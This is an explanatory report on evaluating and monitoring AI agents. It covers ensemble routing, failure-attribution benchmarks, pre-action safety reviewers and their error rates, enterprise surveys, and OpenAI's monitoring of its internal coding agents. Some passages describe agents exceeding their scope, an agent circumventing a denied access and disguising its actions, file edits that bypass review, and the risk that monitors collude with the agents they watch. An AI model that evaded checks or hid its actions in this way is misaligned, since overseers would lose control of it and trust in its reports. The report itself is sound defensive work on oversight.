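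*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on more than 400,000 instances with 33 models. Most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether there is anything to gain before building a router. If one model is best on almost every kind of request, or several models usually tie, routing can't improve accuracy much. It may still save money, which is a good reason to use a router if the company checks that quality hasn't fallen.

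*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, points out that a method that returns one of the models' own answers can't succeed on questions that every model gets wrong. If all of a company's models fail on the same 5% of requests, no vote or router can be right more than 95% of the time. Merging answers can sometimes do better, for example by joining the correct halves of two incomplete answers.

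The study also shows that this limit is easy to mismeasure. Its first version reported that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions. In September, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), a web page about the same research, reported that an audit had traced all 17 to faults in the evaluation. Sixteen were grading errors and one was a cut-off answer, so the corrected number of shared failures was zero. When every model seems to fail on the same request, a company should check the grader first, which requires keeping the full answers and not just the scores.

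### When combining does help

Voting is most useful when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the most common answer can then be correct even if most of the voters are wrong. Suppose ten models calculate quarterly revenue. Four get the right figure, and the other six each make a different arithmetic mistake. The right figure wins with four votes, because each wrong figure has only one. If the six had instead all made the same mistake, such as using the wrong exchange rate, their wrong figure would have won with six votes.

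Choosing models for their differences also helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine. Most of the reported differences were about one question in a hundred or less.

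The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, and left 5.5 more unanswered. For a company, that may be the more valuable result, because it can send a question to a person when the group fails to agree, whereas a wrong answer may go straight into the report. Disagreement is therefore useful for flagging questions to review, even where voting doesn't improve accuracy.

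A mixed group can also provide some protection against attackers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of models made automated judges more resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. It also found that errors in mixed committees differed enough for voting to work in practice on classification tasks. The correlation between errors depends on the task and the models, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Kohli's result, and a company can't assume that a figure from one study applies to its own checks.

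Vendors have begun to sell products that combine models. LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* reports that merging several models' work solved 14 of 21 tasks, compared with 9 for one model. This is weak evidence because the test was small and came from the seller, but the result is plausible for hard tasks that one model often fails. The slowest 5% of turns took about four minutes or more, and LiteLLM advises against using the method when a user is waiting.

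### What to log to find out

To test whether voting on, picking from or merging its models' answers helps, a company needs the answer each model gave before seeing the others' work. It also needs the inputs, because two models that read the same faulty document will probably make the same mistake. The rule for combining answers should have a version number, like the models, because switching from a majority vote to an average can change the results even if the models stay the same.

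The company then needs the correct answers for a sample of cases. Suppose a person reviews 200 drafts that contain a customer's name and finds that two of the checking models each missed 20. If their errors were independent, they would have missed about 2 of the same drafts. If they missed 12 of the same drafts, the correlation is (0.06 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.56. Three such models would count as about 1.4 independent checkers. Begin and colleagues recommend that prediction markets monitor this number, and a company would be just as sensible to recalculate it whenever a supplier updates a model.

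The sample should include cases where all the models agreed. If people review only the disagreements, they will never see the leaks that every model missed, and the models will look more independent than they are. For a leak check, the company should also count missed leaks separately from false alarms, because the models could share one kind of error but not the other.

A router produces no alternative answers to compare, so the company has to create some. It could send a random 1% of requests to every model and keep the extra answers for review without showing them to users. An assistant that receives 100,000 requests a month would provide 1,000 comparisons. The models producing the extra answers must not have access to tools that change anything, or they could send the same email several times.

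The most important comparison is between the combination and the best single model or agent at the same total cost. If three models together cost $3 per report, the company should compare their report with the best one that a single model can produce for $3, perhaps by working longer or checking its own figures, rather than with the result of one $1 call. It should choose the single model on one set of cases and compare it with the combination on another, because the model may have looked best partly by chance on the cases used to choose it.

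## Experiments on automated review: finding bad actions and the step that failed

A good trace can show why a run failed, but someone may have to read hundreds of steps to find the reason. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can find the mistake. They have also tested models that review an agent's actions before those actions take effect. People marked or planted the mistakes in these experiments, so the results include how often the reviewer was wrong. Most vendor documents don't report this.

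### What counts as the step that failed

Failure attribution means identifying which agent, at which step, caused a run to fail. Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs for which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it identifies the right step. Step accuracy is usually lower because there are more steps than agents. In a run with three agents and 100 steps, random guessing would pick the right agent a third of the time and the right step 1% of the time.

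Much of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses the benchmark's definition of a decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction, with all earlier steps unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success.

Suppose the data agent in the quarterly-report workflow converts revenue at the wrong exchange rate and the writing agent copies the figure. A checking agent is supposed to compare the draft with the finance department's total, but it approves the draft. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the data agent's conversion.

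Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the checking agent, because they look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and the report could still be saved until that agent failed to do its job. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, blame the agent that introduced an error that was never repaired. That would be the data agent, or the orchestrator if it had told the data agent to use the wrong rate.

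Both answers are useful, since the company should fix the exchange rate and find out why its check didn't work. But a tool that uses one definition will lose points on a benchmark that uses another.

Some failures have no single decisive error. If the report contains a wrong figure and also reveals a customer's name, correcting only one mistake still leaves the report unacceptable. The formal definition in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) allows for runs that no single correction would fix. *DCFA* (2026) instead chooses the correction that would reduce the failure most. In other runs, any one of several corrections would have worked, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) chooses between them with preset rules about responsibility. Steps other than the chosen one may also contain errors, as *ReCast* (2026) points out.

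### How often models find it

Early results on Who&When were poor. Chen and colleagues cite figures for one simple method, which found the right step in 12.5–13.5% of cases and the right agent in 51.1–54.3%. Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. They found the right step in 43–52% of short runs, which average 9 steps, and 25–39% of long ones, which average 29. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 long runs, so the differences between models mean little.

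Small models may also contain more relevant information than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a model with 7 billion parameters. The classifier correctly identified the failed step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. To use this method, a company would need access to the model's internals and a set of failures with known causes.

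The quality of the record matters as well as the model. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant from 220 failed runs of three systems. Two of the systems are teams of agents that answer research questions. The third is a single agent that repairs software, and the benchmark treats its planning and tool-using parts as separate components. The traces include everything each agent received and metadata such as its instructions and tools. The researchers then removed parts of the record to see how much accuracy fell:

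| What the reviewing model received | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Without the writing agent's inputs, a reviewer can see that it wrote 18% but not whether the data agent had given it 8% or 18%. This is the best evidence so far for recording what agents pass to each other, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

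For the scores in the table, the reviewer also had the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy on full traces fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. A company often starts with less, such as a complaint that something in the report looks wrong.

Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In one of the three systems, Magentic-One, step accuracy was 52% for errors in the last third of the run but 8% for errors in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, when an agent tries to carry it out.

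Chen and colleagues also let the reviewer check a suspect step by rerunning the system from that point. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more runs out of 220. But agents behave differently each time. If a run would succeed on 40% of retries without the correction, one success with it is weak evidence that the correction worked. A company should rerun both the corrected and uncorrected versions several times in a test environment.

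The task is even harder in long runs. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, and half of them continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive error. In one run, a travel-planning agent treated nightly prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected the food budget but not the lodging price.

The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of these runs. A new method compares suspicious steps with the instructions the agent had received, to tell whether the agent introduced the error or inherited it. It found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. It named the right agent 51.1% of the time, but always naming the agent most often at fault in each group of tasks would have been right 40.3% of the time. All the methods ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger model might do better.

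### Auditing how agents use information

BLADE, the method that Guo and colleagues published in October 2026, examines what each agent did with the information it received. It works in three stages:

1. For each step, a model called Jev estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE keeps the links with a probability of at least 30%.
2. For each step, BLADE picks up to two earlier steps that it most likely depends on. Jev then judges whether the later step used that information properly, introduced an error, or passed on or repaired an existing one.
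3. Jev reads the whole run together with these findings and names the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one that the audit did not flag.

In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A link between the two steps shows only where the information came from, while the audit can also find that the second agent changed it.

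Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs without giving it the correct answers. They compared it with seven other strategies, including simply asking Jev to read the whole run and name the step:

| Set of runs | Errors | Simple question: right step | BLADE: right step | BLADE: right agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, long runs | Natural | 24.1% | 31.0% | 58.6% |
| Who&When, short runs | Natural | 50.0% | 54.0% | 66.7% |
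| Magentic-One | Planted | 78.7% | 80.9% | 84.0% |
| DyLAN | Planted | 52.6% | 56.6% | 59.2% |
| MetaGPT | Planted | 54.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five | | 52.0% | 57.6% | 66.8% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the audit. When Guo and colleagues gave Jev only the links between steps, the results were mixed. Adding the audit findings raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets where they tried this.

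Accuracy depended much more on which failures were tested than on the method. BLADE found 31.0% of the natural errors in the long Who&When runs and 80.9% of the errors planted in another set of runs, although Magentic-One produced both sets. Part of the gap is due to length, since the planted runs are shorter. BLADE's accuracy fell to 56.1% on planted runs with more than seven agent steps.

Planted errors also seem easier to identify. When BLADE's audit flagged a decision as introducing an error, that decision was the decisive step 59.5% of the time in the planted Magentic-One runs, but 11.9% of the time in the natural failures in Who&When. An engineer who followed these flags on natural failures would usually look at the wrong step.

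Planted errors can also leave clues in the records. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs with planted errors, a field in the log revealed the altered step because its contents no longer matched. Guo and colleagues removed such fields before testing. A vendor that tests its product on planted faults should do the same.

BLADE cost an estimated $1.90 for all 1,228 runs, or less than a fifth of a cent per run. A company could therefore use something like it on every failed run, as long as engineers use its answer only to decide where to start reading.

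### Whether there is always one culprit

The planted runs come from *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 12,326 failures. The researchers made each one by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. Because the original run had succeeded without the error, they know that the error caused the failure. But this method can't show whether failures in ordinary use also have a single cause.

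*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures often can't be traced to a single step. Three experts independently marked every step in 289 runs as contributing to the failure or not, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, two analysts blame different steps because one expects the agent to search the web first, while the other thinks it could reasonably have started by writing code.

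According to In and colleagues, models get low scores largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. When the researchers asked models several times and accepted any step the experts had marked, the models did much better. But this test is also easier, because the model gets more attempts and more answers count as right.

Ambiguity explains some of the models' low scores on LongRCA Bench, but probably not all of them. Two annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time. If they worked independently and were equally likely to be right, each matched the reference step at most about 63% of the time, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. A model would be unlikely to score much above that, but 24.1% is far below it.

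Human annotators agree more about which agent was responsible for a failure than about which step was. The LongRCA annotators named the same agent 66.1% of the time. Before the TraceElephant experts discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In and colleagues rank steps by the share of experts who marked them, and a ranking like this is probably the most useful kind of result for a company. An engineer can start with the step that every reviewer marked and then consider the others. In the exchange-rate example, both the conversion and the failed check would belong on the list.

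### Reviewing an action before it happens

Failure attribution starts only when someone knows that a run has failed, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that agents can fail silently. Even a correct explanation comes too late if the agent has already done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Another approach is to have a model review each action before the agent carries it out.

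*ToolSafe* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether a proposed tool call is unsafe, given the user's request and everything the agent has done so far. In *OSGuard* (2026), the reviewer can allow an action or block it as either unsafe or unrelated to the task. If it blocks the action, it gives a reason and the agent proposes another.

Such a reviewer needs two scores, a miss rate (the share of bad actions it allows) and a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks), because a low rate on only one of them means little.

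The most detailed public figures concern auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a language model reviews risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, which could persuade it to approve something dangerous. A fast check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one then reconsiders the blocked actions.

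Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same system in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk level was not.

| Test | Number of actions | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: real actions that went too far | 52 | 17% | – |
| Anthropic: invented data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
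| Ji and colleagues: all actions that changed something | 253 | 81.0% | – |
| Ji and colleagues: only the actions the reviewer checked | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Ji and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic's 17% is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

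More than a third of the actions in the independent test never reached the reviewer, because auto mode allows agents to edit files within a project without review. An agent can sometimes edit a file to achieve the same effect as a command that the reviewer would have checked. A company should therefore measure misses across all of the agent's actions, not just those sent for review.

When the reviewer did check a dangerous action and allowed it, Anthropic found that it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) instructs its reviewer to judge separately whether the user authorised an action and whether the action is safe. This seems sensible, because a reviewer may otherwise treat permission as proof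 of safety.

Permission is even harder to judge when one agent directs another. If the orchestrator tells the writing agent to email an outside address, a reviewer that sees only the writing agent's conversation will treat the instruction as the user's. Anthropic reviews the instruction when an agent delegates work and the other agent's actions when the results come back. The first review can block the delegation, but if the second finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results.

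### How people compare

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers, partly because of an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that each tester worked on a coding task and at some point was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

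The experiment supports the concern that people stop reading approval requests when there are too many. But Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate for either side. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

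The result is weak evidence about a finance manager who approves four quarterly reports a year, because that manager has time to read each list of recipients. When an agent asks for approval a hundred times a day, an AI reviewer will probably catch more than a person would, and the company can save human review for the few actions it can't reverse.

### Other reviewers and what their scores leave out

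Tests of other reviewers often give incomplete figures. *SafePred* (2026) compares four reviewers that labelled each step of an agent's run as safe or unsafe. Their accuracy ranged from 78.9% to 90.6% and their false-alarm rates from 2.5% to 6.2%. Calculating the share of unsafe steps they missed also requires knowing how common unsafe steps were. The most accurate reviewer, which had a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, missed about half of the unsafe steps if 10% of all steps were unsafe, and about a fifth if 30% were.

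Some AI reviewers raise many false alarms but miss few unsafe answers. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human annotator checked an AI judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of answers. Among the answers that agents gave with access to their memory, the judge wrongly flagged 112 as unsafe and missed 2 that were unsafe. Counting such a judge's flags would overestimate how often agents break the rules. The judge ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, an old model, so newer ones may be more precise.

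Reviewers also concentrate on forbidden actions, according to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), but an agent can cause harm by failing to do something. If the data agent finds that one region's sales are missing and doesn't tell anyone, the report will be wrong even though every action the agent took was permitted. To catch this, the company has to give the reviewer a list of what the agent must do as well as what it must not do.

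### When bad actions are rare

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when bad actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month, of which 100 are bad, and a reviewer catches 95% of the bad actions but raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It will produce 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be real. If a person spends three minutes on each alert, checking them all will take about 505 hours a month.

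Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few bad actions:

| Bad actions caught | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 83% | 0.4% | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The third row uses Anthropic's rates for ordinary tool calls and for actions that went too far. The last row would suit most security teams, but it is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a company would need to test about 30,000 harmless actions without a false alarm, three times as many as Anthropic tested.

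A second reviewer can remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the reviewer in the first row and made independent mistakes, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain. Two language models often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Anthropic's slower check reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on real actions from 6.6% to 17%.

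The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of a run. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a harmless run as a false alarm if the reviewer intervenes at any step. If each action had a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors were independent, a harmless run of 20 actions would have an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the agent does after it is blocked. In auto mode, the agent usually tries a safer route, so a false alarm may lead to only one retry. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Other agents recover less well. In *AgentGuard* (2026), which added 15 automatic rules to a coding agent, 55 of 300 runs lost useful work. The main remaining problem was that agents gave up on tasks they could have finished.

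A large company can keep the number of alerts manageable. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported themselves. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the miss rate, because both the monitor and the employees may have missed some of the same bad runs.

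Misses are hard to measure because bad actions are rare, which is also why false alarms are so numerous. In the example, the reviewer overlooks 5 bad actions among the roughly 990,000 it allows. If a person checked a random 10,000 of those, the chance of finding even one would be about 5%. The company therefore has to plant bad actions to test its reviewer, but planted ones may be easier to catch. Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of the invented data leaks and 17% of the real actions that went too far, although these were also different kinds of action. A company should expect its reviewer to miss more in real use than in such tests, and should add each real incident it finds to the test set.

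## What surveys and running systems show

Surveys of the people who run agents and records from the agents themselves give some evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, which tests with planted faults can't show. Surveys cover many companies, but they depend on what respondents know, and monitoring vendors paid for several of the surveys. Records document real events, but few companies have published any, and most of the companies that have were describing their own products.

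### How well companies know their agents

Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), a press release from a non-profit security organisation, describes a January online survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Of the respondents, 68% said they were highly confident in their visibility into AI agents, but 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the results.

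At least half of the respondents must have given both answers, because 68% and 82% add up to 150%. The two answers are compatible, although the press release treats them as a contradiction. A company with good scanning tools finds unknown agents because it looks for them. A company that never looks would report no discoveries, so the 18% that found nothing may include some of the worst-informed companies. The headline also goes beyond what the question asked, because an agent is no longer unknown once a company has discovered it.

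Other answers give better reasons to doubt the respondents' confidence. According to the page for the Cloud Security Alliance's full report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% of respondents monitor their agents mostly at intervals, so an agent created for a single task could start and finish between two checks. Only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully. A forgotten agent may keep its credentials. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require human approval, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically.

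A larger survey found a similar gap between confidence and ability. *Organizations struggle to track and secure AI agents in the cloud* (Riley, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries. Of these, 97% were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI applications and the components those depend on, but only 36% could monitor AI behaviour in production. Two in five could not reconstruct what an agent had done.

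One likely reason is that 53% log agents' activity under a developer's identity or access token, so investigators must first separate the agent's actions from the developer's.

Some companies haven't decided who should monitor their AI. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT operations staff and engineers by Splunk, a monitoring vendor owned by Cisco. In the survey, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring. Another question found that 85% considered it important to see hallucinations, but only 58% said they could monitor for them effectively.

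Even the 58% may be too high. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 56% of the respondents could not measure the quality of their agents' output. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% believed they could catch invented answers even though they could not measure quality. About half also said their monitoring tools weren't built for AI. Splunk sells newer tools and benefits from that finding, but it surveyed the engineers who do this work, and they have little reason to exaggerate their own shortcomings.

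### Why incident rates can't be compared

Estimates of how many companies have had trouble with agents range from about half to nearly all. In the Token Security survey, 65% reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. In a companion survey for the agent-security vendor Zenity, the figure was 47%. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations in the Zenity survey had agents exceed their intended permissions.

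In the trade press, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey by the research firm EMA. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers one by the security vendor Trellix, in which 95% of companies reported an "insider risk" from agents.

| Survey | Who answered | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity, September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
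| Zenity, same survey | The same | Agents exceeding their intended permissions | 53% |
| Token Security, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| EMA, published September 2026 | Enterprises | Agents acting beyond their intended scope | 65% |
| Trellix, published October 2026 | 600 chief information security officers | Insider risk from agents | 95% |

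The 47% and 65% in the first and third rows don't show that incidents rose over a few months, because Zenity asked about security incidents while Token Security asked about any incident related to an agent. For example, an agent that accidentally deletes a shared folder might count only in Token Security's survey.

The quarterly report that went to an outside address shows how much the definitions matter. It would probably count as a security incident because it exposed data, but not as an agent exceeding its permissions, since the writing agent was allowed to send email. Whether it was beyond the agent's intended scope depends on what the company intended, which it may never have written down. A security officer could also report an insider risk from the writing agent even if it had never made a mistake.

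A larger company is also more likely to report an incident if it runs more agents. If each agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year and incidents are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 5% for a company with 5 agents and 63% for a company with 100 equally safe agents. None of these survey rates measures incidents per agent or per run.

Better monitoring can also raise the rate, because companies can report only the incidents they know about. A company that installs a good monitoring product might go from no known incidents to five even if its agents behave as they did before.

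Vendors sometimes stretch the figures further. Zenity's chief executive called scope violations routine for nine in ten organisations. This seems to count everyone except the 8% who said that agents never exceed their permissions, although only 53% reported any violations. The Token Security figures also need care. The press release says that 61% reported data exposure, but this probably means 61% of those with an incident, because it also says that every respondent had a material impact. If so, about 40% of all respondents had data exposed.

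Despite these problems, the surveys are good evidence that trouble with agents is not rare among companies that use them. They are much less useful for judging whether it is getting worse or how one company compares with the average.

### How much companies let agents do alone

Surveys also report different levels of autonomy. Only 13% of the Token Security respondents described their agents as fully autonomous, while 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and 49% can audit every agent action. These answers are compatible, because a company that lets its data agent run queries freely but has a person approve every email would belong to both the 53% and the 70%.

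The largest survey grouped very different kinds of autonomy together. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that between 54% and 59%, depending on the type of AI, said their systems could either act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. The types included predictive models and older automation software. Even a spam filter acts without routine review, so a high figure is neither new nor necessarily alarming.

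The 87% in the article's title is the share of respondents who said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control how it uses AI. A manager who only wanted faster approvals could agree with that statement, and 87% also said AI projects need faster authorisation, so the result is weak evidence that managers want stricter monitoring. The article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy, but doesn't name a sponsor.

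Among respondents whose companies had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing visibility, losing control or losing track of agents' permissions. There are no matching figures for companies that moved slowly, so these results can't show that speed caused the problems.

A survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat appears to show companies becoming more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Respondents were counted as trusting agents if their organisation already let them make some changes to live systems based only on automated tests, or was building systems to allow this within a year. In August, 32% already allowed it and 24% were working towards it, so many of the companies counted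 as "trusting" had not yet let an agent make such changes.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that use autonomous agents. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop of 19 percentage points between two samples of that size. Plumb also notes that more of the August respondents made final decisions on buying AI, but that the share fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%.

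However, the two surveys had different respondents, all of whom chose to take part. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the same two months. Companies don't usually adopt software that quickly, so some of the difference between the surveys probably comes from who responded rather than from companies changing their minds. Surveying the same companies twice would show much more reliably whether they had.

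VentureBeat's respondents had some reason for caution. Of those whose organisations test AI before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers in the past year. The figure doesn't show how many features passed and worked well, but it supports monitoring after release as well as testing before it.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

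OpenAI has published some of the most detailed information about monitoring agents at work. In March 2026, it described how it supervises the coding agents its own employees use. These agents are a sensitive case because some can reach company systems and read the code for their own safeguards.

According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each session of OpenAI's internal coding agents after it ends. It receives the whole conversation, including instructions, the agent's private reasoning, tool calls and their results. It checks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with company rules, then assigns a category and a severity. People see only the sessions that look suspicious, which limits how much of employees' work others read. Less than 0.1% of the traffic is not monitored, mainly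 from unusual or local setups.

The review happens within 30 minutes after a session ends, and the system then alerts the teams that investigate. This can leave time to revoke a credential before the next run, but any email sent during the session has already gone out. OpenAI hopes reviews will eventually be fast enough to check actions before they happen.

In five months, no real conversation reached the highest severity level, reserved for serious cases such as an agent coherently scheming against its users. There were about 1,000 moderate alerts, or about seven a day, which a small team can investigate. There were tens of millions of runs in that time, and if the total was 20 million, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 runs.

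Most of the problems came from agents that tried too hard to finish a task. Some worked around restrictions when a request inadvertently encouraged it. In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several ways around the block and disguised what it was doing before settling on a permitted approach. Investigators found that the agent's instructions had encouraged this. OpenAI rewrote them, which made similar cases less common but didn't eliminate them. The monitor helped fix a cause as well as catch a bad run, which is probably the strongest argument for reviewing agents after the fact.

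The monitor flagged every case that employees reported, but it could still have missed most of the misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 runs, 20 obviously and 80 in ways that are hard to notice, and employees report 10 of the obvious cases. A monitor that catches only the 20 obvious cases will flag all 10 reported cases but miss 80% of the misbehaviour.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence when it rests on few reports. If employees had reported only five cases, and those were a random sample of all the bad runs, catching all five would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor catches at least 55% of bad runs. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. The monitor made no mistakes in a separate sabotage test, but OpenAI says that test was easier than real use in several ways.

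Another worry is that the reviewer and the agents are both OpenAI models, so if those models began to scheme, the reviewer might deliberately not report it. One of the researchers behind the system accepts this concern but argues that the most capable models are still the best reviewers for now, partly because the main problem so far is agents that focus excessively on completing the task. OpenAI also uses several monitors, including older models, to check each run.

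This is a reasonable answer for overeager agents, which have no obvious reason to protect each other. It is less convincing for scheming, because the evidence that no scheming has occurred comes largely from the same monitors. Older models help only if they make different mistakes from newer ones, and models from one developer may share many mistakes. The monitors also depend on reading the agents' reasoning, which most companies would find harder to do because only some commercial agents make their reasoning visible.

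### How people approve and interrupt agents

In surveys, many users say they supervise their agents with care. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Anthropic has published records of how people use Claude Code that cover similar behaviour:

| Behaviour | What practitioners reported | What Anthropic's records show |
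|---|---|---|
| Judging requests | 47.7% read them carefully, and 20.6% approve by default | Users approve 97% of requests |
| Relaxing over time | 33.6% have become less careful | Full automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions for new users to over 40% for experienced ones |
| Intervening | 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop agents | Users interrupt about 5% of turns when new and 9% when experienced |

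One column counts people and the other counts turns, so a person who interrupts an agent once a month is included in the 69.2% but adds almost nothing to the share of turns. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are for harmless commands that a careful user would also approve. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 39% of plans that users reject. But users may reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the two rates would differ even if users read everything.

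Users' settings are clearer evidence that many have stopped reviewing individual actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that relies on employees to approve risky actions should check their settings, because employees may have turned off the approval step.

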